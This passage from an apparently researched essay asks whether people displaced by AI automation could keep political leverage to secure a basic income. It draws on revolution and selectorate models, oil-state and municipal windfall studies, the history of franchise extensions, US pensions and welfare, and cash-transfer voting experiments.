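The model also assumes that the poor can act together. Revolutionaries can refuse to share the winnings with anyone who stayed at home, so nobody gains by leaving the risk to others. Acemoglu and Robinson set aside the problem of getting everyone to act at once. Displaced office workers might struggle both to prevent free riding and to coordinate. An essay in The New Republic compares them to a diaspora, because companies eliminate their roles before they come to see themselves as a group. The steelworkers of the past shared a trade, a workplace and an opponent. The essay says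 that losing work could itself become a basis for solidarity, though probably a slow one.

The historical record supports the argument only in part. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the British electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came a year after riots in Hyde Park. But *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined all the democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by rulers might explain up to about a third. That third covers several theories, including one in which rulers share power so that citizens will fight their wars. In more than two thirds of cases, rulers lost power through their own mistakes while trying to keep it. Displaced people might win a share through such mistakes, but they couldn't plan on it.

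The strongest reason to bargain early may be that AI companies still need public consent. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters who are shut out of a boom will be furious, and "may well stop the boom from arriving at all." They can do that without a revolution, for instance by electing people who refuse permits for data centres. This leverage is strongest before the machines are built.

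### How few people a ruler must pay

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as one player facing a single crowd. Selectorate theory is instead about how many supporters a ruler needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs, such as the generals in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a simple two-party democracy.

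Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend and can either split it among its coalition of backers or pay for clean water, which is worth 1 to each person in the country. With ten backers, cash gives each of them 100, so the ruler pays cash and the country goes without clean water. With more than a thousand backers, cash gives each of them less than 1, so an equally selfish ruler pays for clean water to keep their support.

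The size of the selectorate also matters. If a ruler has ten backers from a selectorate of 1,000, a backer who defects to a rival has only about a 1% chance of a lasting place in the rival's inner circle, and so will stay loyal even if the ruler keeps most of the money. If the ruler has 500 backers, the chance is 50%, and the ruler has to offer nearly as much as the rival would.

A universal basic income, like the clean water, reaches everyone, whether or not the ruler needs them. Rulers now depend on soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and civil servants, among others, and automation could remove many of them from the winning coalition. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series on AI and political power, describes a similar change in its chapter on the social contract, warning that "the keys to power" might come to run entirely through land, capital, resources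 and control over AI. Citizens would still be in the selectorate, but only free elections would keep them in the winning coalition. A ruler who could cancel an election with an automated police force would have little reason to pay them a basic income.

### What the state loses by neglecting people

Even a ruler with no fear of revolt has reason to spend on people's health and education if their work produces the income. *The Intelligence Curse* mainly argues that AI removes this incentive. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the people above them, until capital and AI matter more to production than people do. The powerful then lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, as the rulers of some oil states already have. Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that helps people do their work over AI that replaces them, and they want AI to be more widely held and institutions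 to be more democratic. Most of these measures would preserve leverage that people already have, so they would have to happen before automation goes far.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state depends on its citizens for tax revenue, for security and to run the legal system, and that AI can reduce all three kinds of dependence while making the state more capable. A government that earns most of its revenue from AI companies will care more about those companies' profits than about citizens' skills. If machines do the policing, there are no officers to refuse an order, and courts that run on AI need fewer human judges and lawyers who might object. Unlike in the revolution models, nobody has to plan this, and each ministry that automates its own work might be making a sensible choice.

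Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the change to reach military power too. Throughout history, the owners of capital have needed other people to produce goods and fight wars. Once they don't, they have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho describes this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. In this scenario, a few AI companies acquire the power to strike. They could shut a whole country out of applications it relies on, with much the same effect as a general strike.

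Some of the formal work adds little to these arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines people's economic power as their share of all labour income, including the "wages" of AI. As AI labour expands and human wages fall, that share goes to zero, but this follows almost directly from the definition. By this measure, someone who lived on dividends and voted at shareholder meetings would have no economic power.

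### When owners can choose force

In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, the elite can redistribute income or reform, but they can't repress. Their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, adds repression, and elites then concede democracy only when repression costs enough. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) extends the choice to automation. In its model, workers own no capital, and the state, which acts for the owners, can limit automation, pay for public services, or use force.

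Each worker gets a rough private signal of how strong the regime is, then decides whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough others join. Those who join give up their wages, and if they win, workers take over the capital. Leaving aside any other costs of revolt, the chance that the owners survive is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{labour share}}{\text{capital share}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how attractive a successful revolt is. With $\beta = 2$, the owners have a 75% chance of survival when the labour share is 60%, and only about 21% when it is 30%.

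A single firm ignores the danger of revolt because its own robots barely change the odds, but owners as a group can't. If limiting automation were the state's only tool, the threat of revolt would protect jobs, because the state would choose the level of automation that maximizes total wages, even though that means producing less.

In this model, public services let owners automate more because the state can take the services away from workers who revolt. Rebels would lose them along with their wages, so fewer workers revolt. A basic income that rebels kept would deter nobody, so owners have a reason to make any payment conditional on not revolting.

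Near full automation, the owners' best tax rate is half of all income. Suppose output is 100, $\beta$ is 2, and workers value a unit of public spending at three units of wages, as in several of the paper's illustrations. The owners keep 50 and have a 75% chance of surviving, so they expect 37.5. If they instead use force that costs 30 and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt, they keep 70 with a 95% chance and expect 66.5. At that risk of revolt, force would have to cost more than about 60 for sharing to give them a higher expected income.

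A stronger threat of revolt makes force more attractive. If $\beta$ rises to 2.5, sharing leaves the owners with a 60% chance of survival and an expected payoff of 30, and force is the better choice until it costs about 68. Only a weak threat leads to lasting redistribution, because a small payment is enough to deal with it. When the threat is of intermediate strength, a country may start by sharing and switch to force as it accumulates capital, because force costs the same fraction of output however much the economy automates, while the payments needed to keep the peace grow as wages shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could also make force cheaper. They find the same long-run result when firms can invent new kinds of work for people.

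The model is discouraging for people who want to bargain early. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a society that starts as a democracy, where workers vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Near full automation, the owners back a coup if that tax takes more from them than force would. If force costs 30% of output and carries a 5% risk of revolt, they accept a tax of up to 33.5%. If force costs only 10%, the limit falls to 14.5%. In this model, a modest guarantee might therefore outlast a generous one.

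These results depend on the strong assumptions that owners act as one bloc, that they know what a coup will cost, and that the security forces obey. The historical evidence is also mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who protested against displacement, but US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. Above all, the model divides society into people who own capital and people who own none. If every worker also held shares, a revolt would put their own dividends at risk and the owners would have less to fear, so the owners might choose quite differently between sharing money and using force.

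Voters might also decide how much work to automate. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (2025), assume that households support automation more when a larger share of their income comes from capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour income, one-person-one-vote systems automate less than the market would, while one-dollar-one-vote systems may automate too much. More concentrated wealth widens both gaps. Giving the typical voter capital would therefore make them more willing to automate, since less of their income would depend on a wage.

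### Whether a basic income could last without leverage

Sceptics of UBI often base their arguments on these models. Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, argues that people's leverage comes from their work, so in a fully automated economy each person becomes a net burden. Automated police and soldiers would rule out rebellion, and AI-generated media could keep people too divided and misinformed to organise one. Lermen also questions the people promising a universal income, noting that Elon Musk promised a "universal high income" but cut off funding for foreign aid, including HIV treatment, as one of his first moves in government.

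Against this, Trammell and Ho point out that rich states already support people who do not work. That isn't conclusive, because pensioners vote and most of them used to work. But Trammell and Ho also explain how this support could continue even if the recipients had no leverage.

One explanation is that the rich could hold one another to an agreement to share. Today, if one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect act against the cheat by funding the courts that enforce payment. Each keeps paying partly to avoid the same treatment. Suppose ten owners each pay 5 a year into a basic income, and any owner who stops loses 8 a year to penalties that the other nine enforce. Nobody gains by stopping alone, so the payments continue, whatever the recipients do.

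The weakness is that all ten owners would be better off if they agreed to stop paying together. Each would save 5, and nobody would enforce the penalty. They could keep enforcing contracts and property rights among themselves while dropping everyone else from the deal. Trammell and Ho make a similar point about what they call a philanthropic equilibrium, in which owners of robots cooperate only with other owners who give money to the public every year. A shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income that depends on the wealthy policing one another is sturdier because laws and courts back it, but it could fail in the same way.

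Owners of capital might also want people to have money to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which mass production gets cheaper with scale and people buy different things as they get richer. If AI shrinks the middle class, it can undermine the mass market and hurt owners too, so they share an interest in making sure customers can afford to buy. But each owner would prefer the others to pay, and owners who can have machines make whatever they want may not need a mass market. Customers probably keep their leverage longest over companies that sell cheap goods to millions of people.

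The models disagree about which forms of leverage would survive.

| Model or argument | What makes the powerful share | What is left after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Robinson | The threat of revolt, then the vote | The vote, by assumption, and revolt while it still pays |
| Selectorate theory | The ruler needs supporters | The vote, if elections still decide who rules |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | People's work is worth investing in | Very little, unless people act beforehand |
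| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Citizens supply taxes, security and law | Each form weakens as AI takes over the function |
| Carvalho | Capital and armies need people | Almost none, while AI companies gain leverage |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The threat of revolt | The threat, though a strong one brings repression |
| Jacobs and Zamparelli | The typical voter lives on wages | The vote, if wealth doesn't buy political power |
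| Saint-Paul | Owners need a mass market | Customers' leverage, only if they still have income |
| Trammell and Ho | The rich enforce payment on one another | The arrangement itself, until the rich renegotiate |

Votes and revolt appear most often in the last column. A vote counts only if the losing side accepts the result, and revolt is dangerous for everyone. Unlike a strike, neither stops production simply because people refuse to work.

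### A switch in place of a strike

Trammell and Ho's kill switches, which would let citizens shut down machines they own, would restore that kind of refusal. In the hundred-person country from earlier, with output of 100, each person might control machines that produce 1 a year. If the owners or the state stopped a payment of 0.6, a citizen could switch off those machines and cut output by 1. Citizens could make this threat every day, so in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms $q$ would be close to 1. Promises of future payments would then be believable even without any other institution.

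*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper mainly about AI and national security, also looks for an arrangement that would give people leverage "akin to how laborers currently have the power to withhold their work", alongside a possible tax on AI services with rebates.

A switch would create problems that a strike doesn't have, and citizens would still have to act together to have much effect, because one person's machines are a tiny part of the economy. Someone whose machines ran a hospital or a power station could demand far more than a fair share. Criminals or foreign governments could steal the switches or force people to use them, and poor citizens might sell theirs. The state could also disable the switches, and it would have the most reason to do so when people needed them.

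Somebody would also have to install the technical means of sharing control. Trammell and Ho think a state could do this more cheaply, or at least faster, than millions of small shareholders asking companies to modify their equipment. But the owners would have to accept the changes or a government would have to overrule them, and people would need leverage to bring about either. Trammell and Ho expect the technical options for sharing control to grow as technology advances, but the politically feasible ones may at some point become fewer.

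## Cross-country studies of states that do not need their people's taxes or labour

Some governments already need little tax or labour from their people. A state that sells oil can pay its soldiers and civil servants while taxing almost nobody, and an oil field employs few workers. Political scientists have studied such states for half a century, and their findings are the closest available evidence on how rulers behave when their revenue does not come from their citizens.

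### The rentier state

Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed it in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. His definition also requires that the rents go straight to the state and that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while the majority only distribute or spend it.

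An automated economy would fit the idea that only a few people generate the wealth even better than an oil state does. It would be a worse fit for the idea that the state receives the money directly, because AI rents would go first to private companies unless the state owned them or took most of their profits.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collected three explanations of why such states are rarely democratic. Under the "rentier effect", people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say, and rulers can also buy off opponents and stop independent groups from forming. Under the "repression effect", rulers spend oil money on soldiers and police. Under the "modernization effect", oil can make a country rich without the education and specialised jobs that growth usually brings, which give people more power against elites. AI might have a similar effect by making the skills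 people already have worth less.

Not every specialist accepts the link between tax and democracy. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to ask governments to account for the money. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the thesis on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and compared the scores with fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's own earlier score. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For a state with fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria,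 that amounts to about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the thesis, since farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

Ross estimates that oil harms democracy most in poor countries. An oil find worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower its democracy score by 0.93 if the average income were $800, but by 0.16 if it were $8,000. AI wealth is arriving first in countries with average incomes far above $8,000. This is some comfort, but an oil find doesn't usually put office workers out of a job, as AI could.

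The main weakness of the result, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This method, which economists call country fixed effects, helps account for the many ways oil states differ from other states that a researcher can't measure, such as their colonial history.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to test whether 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals each became less democratic as their resource income rose. Eight did, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

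Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and objected to the comparison. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while similar states without oil go from 20 to 60, the oil state looks unharmed, or even helped, when compared with its own past. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when much of the world grew more democratic but oil states did so to a lesser extent.

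Their other objection is about timing. No country produced $100 worth of oil per head before 1918. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate, the producing governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per head count as producers. The effect remains when country fixed effects are included.

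So Haber and Menaldo seem to be right about most of the past two centuries but wrong about the past few decades. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change, and the size of the effect depends on the year they choose for the break. If oil income rises by about $2,600 a head, the democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. Even with the later date, oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the producing countries. Andersen and Ross think the true effect is larger, since other studies find that oil keeps autocracies in power but has no average effect on democracies. Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, reports that oil states in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

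Oil seems to have done little political harm while private companies kept much of the rent, and more once governments had it, which is a problem for anyone who wants the state to collect the AI surplus. A state-owned AI company could give a ruler the same advantages as a national oil company, which many rulers have used to hand out favours and hide the accounts. But if private companies keep the rent, displaced people get no income from it. The better lesson may be that a new source of revenue is safer in the state's hands if voters can still remove the government when the money arrives. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through large inflows of resource money, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

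### Work without leverage in the Gulf

Oil states still need workers, but the Gulf monarchies mostly don't need their own citizens to do the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, who work in jobs such as construction and cleaning and cannot vote. Migrants who strike can lose their residency. Work gives people little leverage if an employer can replace them and the state can deport them.

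Citizens do better, although they have little formal power over their rulers. Many have well-paid government jobs, and the state subsidises their housing, fuel and health care. A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may therefore still pay them generously, but much of this generosity seems to come from fear of revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free food for over a year. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts such payments, which rise when revolt threatens and are not guaranteed once the threat passes.

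The state also decides who belongs to the paid group. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim on many state benefits. An automated country would similarly have to decide whether to include each recent immigrant.

The Gulf is an imperfect guide to a state that needs neither its people's taxes nor their labour, because Gulf rulers still rely on citizens to staff the ministries and command the army. They also have small populations, and an oil state with 300,000 citizens can afford to be generous in a way that one with 100 million can't.

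### Windfalls and local corruption

Comparing countries always leaves some doubt about what else differs between them. Several researchers have instead compared towns within one country, where the laws and political parties are the same.

In Brazil, federal transfers to a town jump when its population passes certain thresholds, so towns just above a threshold get more money than otherwise similar towns just below it. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) combined these jumps with corruption reports from federal audits of randomly chosen towns. When transfers rose by 10%, the share of towns with some corruption rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the share with severe violations by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

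Their explanation is that voters judge a mayor by the services they see, since they can't see what the mayor steals. Services are

$$g = \theta(\tau - r)$$

where $\tau$ is the budget, $r$ is the amount stolen and $\theta$ is the mayor's competence. Suppose the budget is 100 and voters expect an average mayor, with a competence of 1, to steal 10. They expect services worth 90. A mayor who steals 15 delivers 85 and looks about 6% less competent than average. If the budget is 200, the same extra theft cuts services from 190 to 185, and the mayor looks less than 3% below average. Theft becomes harder to notice as the budget grows, so mayors steal more. Politics then attracts more people who want to steal, and weaker opponents make the mayor's job safer still.

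The prediction fits the data well, and Brollo and colleagues also found that voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold. A fund that collected the AI surplus would have a far larger budget than any Brazilian town, so skimming would be harder to see.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, studied the royalties that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras has to pay, part of which go to towns near the oil. Towns with more oil reported more spending on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households. But surveys and administrative records showed that services and household incomes had improved much less than this spending implied, if at all. In a 2009 version of the paper, they called the difference "missing money". They found that municipal workers' houses had grown in oil-rich towns but other residents' houses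 hadn't. Nor had people moved to these towns, as they might have if life there had improved. In the town with the most oil, a survey found that many residents had little idea how much money their local government received.

Missing money is easier to notice in a direct payment than in a public service, because few people know what a clinic should cost but everyone can tell whether a promised 1,000 has arrived. Recipients still can't see what fund managers or contractors took before the government set the amount.

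Neither Brazilian study shows whether towns would have wasted tax money just as badly. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared oil royalties with property taxes in Colombian towns, which receive both. Royalties move with the world oil price, which no Colombian town can influence. Property tax revenue jumps when a national agency revalues a town's land and buildings, and the timing is largely the agency's decision. Martínez could therefore estimate what towns achieved with an extra peso from each source.

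In Colombian towns, extra property tax improved school enrolment and water quality, and made it more likely that every poor resident had health insurance. These effects were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount in royalties, which were close to zero, although the law required towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets. Towns could spend most property tax as they liked. Royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute mayors and remove them from office. Property tax seemed to reduce that risk and to encourage protests about public services, but both results could be due to chance.

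Martínez also checked whether royalties did worse because they fluctuate or because they paid for projects that take years to finish, but neither explained the gap. The result may depend on the country, though. He cites a study of Norwegian towns by Borge and colleagues, in which hydroelectric income reduced the efficiency of public spending less than other revenue did.

Researchers disagree about whether towns that receive royalties tax less, which is the first step in the rentier argument. Castaneda found that after a 2012 reform changed how Colombia shares out royalties, towns that gained royalties collected less tax and those that lost royalties collected more. Ome, Giles Álvarez and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of natural resources funds*, found no effect of royalty windfalls on local tax revenue in Colombia.

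### Whether taxpayers watch more closely

Colombian taxpayers may have watched their mayors more closely because the money was theirs. Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested this idea with 1,863 people in Indonesia, using a public awareness campaign to vary whether they thought of government revenue as taxes or as a windfall, and how much information they received. People were more motivated to monitor and punish a government when they paid taxes, according to *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, the Center for Global Development's notice for a talk on the study.

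The result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2022 check that reproduced seven of the study's eight claims from Paler's data and code. That confirms the calculations, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere would behave the same way. *Accountability and taxation*, a later experiment, also found that taxation increases the demand for accountability, though not in every version of the tax tested.

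Whether people feel that the money is theirs may be what matters, and a tax is only one way to create that feeling. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this with a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They kept the size of the local budget the same but varied whether it came from taxes or mining fees, and how strongly they presented it as belonging to residents. It was easier to create a sense of ownership over taxes than over mining fees. But many residents were barely aware of the taxes they paid, which weakened their sense of ownership too.

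An AI fund would start at a disadvantage because its money would look more like a mining fee than a tax. Supporters could call it a dividend on common property, but the Peruvian results suggest that the name alone might have little effect. Some economists have proposed that oil states pay out the oil money to their people and then tax part of it back, so that people notice what the government takes.

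Taxing an AI dividend might make people watch the government more closely, but it wouldn't restore their leverage. A worker who refuses to pay income tax withholds money the state doesn't yet have. If people refused to pay a tax on their dividend, the state could deduct it from the next payment. The experiments measure how much people want to hold a government to account, but they don't test whether the government has any reason to listen.

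### What revolt and military service won

Historical studies give better evidence on what makes governments respond to their people. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory that elites extended the vote out of fear, using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They couldn't measure fear directly, so they counted revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which alarm a government but are unlikely to be caused by its own plans for the vote. They found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events nearby. They also found some evidence that war prompted reform, and little or none for most of the other theories they tested.

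Neighbouring revolutions may also spread ideas, and a government might have reformed because its own supporters had come to believe in a wider vote, rather than out of fear. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), by Aidt and Raphaël Franck, examined the role of fear more directly. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Voters who lived near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

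The Act gave the vote to better-off men with property, and the labourers got very little. The government hanged 19 rioters and shipped nearly 500 to Australia, and most rural labourers did not get the vote until 1884. This is the closest historical parallel to a revolt by displaced workers, and most of the gains went to people who had not rioted.

Military service may have been a better bargaining tool. In 1918, after Britain had conscripted millions of men, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30, which increased the electorate from under 8 million to about 21 million. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

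In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies in the First World War with countries that didn't, and found that top income tax rates rose far more in those that did. The American top rate, for example, went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They argue that conscription made people think it fair to tax the rich heavily, because the state was already taking poor men's labour and sometimes their lives.

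Both kinds of leverage were limited to a particular period. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato traced the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The need for mass armies lasted roughly a century, starting when railways made it possible to move and supply millions of soldiers and ending when precision weapons began to make such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

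However, force and military service don't explain every gain. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody planned to conscript them or feared they would start a revolution. They won it by petitioning and by persuading men who could already vote. Displaced people could do the same if those with power were open to persuasion.

### Pensioners and welfare recipients

Millions of people already live on public money without working. In the United States, retired people have kept and even improved their benefits, while poor families on cash welfare have lost much of theirs. Neither group can strike, so the ability to strike can't explain the difference.

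Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the public pension, led its recipients to organise in its defence. Older Americans were once among the least politically active age groups. Pensions gave them money, time for politics because they could stop working, and a shared interest to defend, and organisations such as AARP grew up to represent them. Richer people usually take a larger part in politics than poorer people, but Campbell found the opposite on Social Security, because poorer pensioners depend more on the payments.

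Politicians have learned to be careful about cutting Social Security. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. Payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. When Congress cut future benefits in 1983 by raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, it delayed the change for years so that it would affect people who were then still young.

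Cash welfare for poor families, by contrast, has eroded. In 1996 Congress replaced the old programme with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives the states a fixed sum of about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has never raised that sum to keep up with inflation, and by 2024 prices had roughly doubled, so the grant had lost about half its value. States may also spend it on much besides cash. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, calculated that 68 of every 100 poor families received cash assistance in 1996, and 21 in 2020.

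Pensioners and welfare recipients differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Over 50 million people receive retirement benefits, and most are reliable voters. About 2 million receive TANF, and most of those are children, who can't vote. Pensioners paid Social Security taxes for decades and feel they have earned the money, while welfare recipients have to prove to an official that they're poor. That experience may discourage them from taking part in politics. In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), Joe Soss found that people on the welfare programme before TANF learned to see government as unresponsive and took less part in politics, while people on federal disability insurance did not. Many of those on disability insurance had also stopped working for good, so losing work didn't by itself make people passive.

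A universal payment to displaced people would have many of the pension's strengths. It would reach a very large number of voters, it wouldn't require proof of poverty, and a legislature could tie it to prices or to output. If Campbell is right, the payment could also create a political movement.

But pensioners have two sources of support that displaced people might lack. They can base their claim on past work, which a 25-year-old who has never found a job couldn't do. Their pensions are also paid largely by workers who expect to grow old, and who would cut their own future pensions by voting for cuts now. Few owners of AI companies expect to need a basic income, so they don't have the same reason to protect it.

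## Experiments and election studies on transfers and votes

A payment to people without jobs will last longer if politicians gain something by keeping it, most obviously votes. If recipients reward the party that pays them, rival parties have a reason to promise the same, but a governing party could also use the money to stay in power or threaten to withhold it from opponents. Most of the evidence comes from Latin American programmes that pay poor families cash each month, usually on condition that their children attend school and have medical check-ups.

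### Whether a payment wins votes

Governments may send money to places that already support them, or to places they fear losing. Either practice distorts a simple comparison of how recipients and non-recipients vote. The better studies rely on cases where chance, or something close to it, decided who received the money.

In Uruguay, a left-wing coalition took office in 2005, after a severe economic crisis, and launched a temporary programme called PANES for the poorest households. It paid about $70 a month, more than half the average income that applicant households had reported. Almost one household in ten received it. Researchers scored each applicant's likely income from facts such as schooling and household goods. Families just under a cut-off got the money, while nearly identical families just above it didn't. Applicants couldn't tailor their answers to qualify, because the researchers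 wrote the formula months after the survey.

In *Government transfers and political support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) studied 1,942 households near the eligibility cut-off for Uruguay's PANES programme. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than non-recipients to prefer the new government to the previous one, which about 77% of those who just missed out also did. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap was still 8 to 12 points in a survey soon after PANES ended. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters know little about politicians and treat a payment as evidence of whose side a government is on, which could explain why support can continue after the payments stop, though they can't rule out gratitude. Part of the lasting effect may also have come from the food card, which former recipients still had while other families in the successor programme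 were waiting for theirs. The study measured opinions rather than votes because Uruguay held no national election between 2005 and 2008.

Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of their income. To evaluate it, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start in September 1998 and made 186 others wait until January 2000, six months before a presidential election. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) compared voting in 417 precincts that contained these villages. Early enrolment raised turnout by 5.3 points and the share of adults who voted for the governing party, the PRI, by 3.7 points. The opposition parties' votes hardly changed, so De La O concluded that the programme brought out people who would otherwise not have voted. Threats to withdraw the cash are an unlikely explanation, since both groups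 were receiving it by election day and had as much to lose.

That result depended on matching votes, which Mexico counts by precinct, to population, which it counts by village. De La O had matched them by village name, although separate offices had chosen the names. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, redid the matching with map coordinates. One precinct in the state of San Luis Potosí held six hamlets with a combined 97 people, but name matching had put a town of more than 100,000 in it. Imai and colleagues report in their appendix that De La O's population figure was wrong for 71.3% of the precincts. With the corrected data, Progresa had no statistically significant effect on turnout or on the PRI's vote.

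Imai and colleagues also ran a very large experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance programme, and found no effect on the governing party's vote in 2006. They think this is to be expected when every major party supports a programme and no official can steer it, because voters then have no reason to thank one party. But the estimates are imprecise. In one check covering 129 groups of precincts, the estimated effect on the party's vote share was −0.9 points with a standard error of 2.2, so a gain of about 3 points would also fit the data.

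The size of the payment may matter too. Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (*Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution*, 2016) analysed two experiments in Honduras. Small transfers before the 2001 election had no effect on turnout or on the incumbent's vote, while larger ones before the 2013 election did. The Uruguayan payment was large relative to income, and a new government had advertised it heavily as its own. Progresa was smaller, and its rules deliberately kept political parties out of it. These differences could explain why one programme won support and the other probably didn't, although the Uruguayan study also measured families' stated opinions rather than their votes.

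Taking a payment away may affect votes more than granting it. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that in Brazil, expanded benefits raised turnout but won incumbents little lasting support, while voters seem to have punished incumbents when benefits were lost. If the same held for an AI dividend, politicians would gain little by introducing it and risk a lot by abolishing it, but they would risk less by letting inflation erode it.

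### When recipients join the opposition

A Ugandan programme seems to have helped the government's opponents. In 2008 the government invited groups of young people in the poor north to propose small businesses, such as carpentry or tailoring. Of 535 eligible groups, 265 won grants in a lottery. The grants averaged $382 a person, about a year's income for a typical applicant. Four years later, the winners earned 38% more than those who lost the lottery.

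*Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) compares how grant winners and losers acted in the 2011 election. President Yoweri Museveni had been in power since the 1980s, and 88% of the losers said they had voted for him, while the share among the winners was 4 points lower. About 7% of the winners had joined or worked for an opposition party, compared with about 4% of the losers. Yet the winners liked the opposition no better than the losers did. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many people had kept quiet about their preferences because they depended on the ruling party's favours, and that a better income allowed them to act on those preferences. In support of this, people who earned more were more likely to back the opposition publicly, and party operatives were slightly less likely to mobilise grant winners to vote.

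This account is plausible but not firmly established, because the researchers hadn't planned to study politics and relied on what people told them. Recipients who credited the government with the programme leaned less towards the opposition than other recipients, as did those who remembered being chosen by lottery, but both differences could be due to chance. Blattman and colleagues used milder wording in the version they published in 2018, reporting that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party and that their support for the opposition rose slightly.

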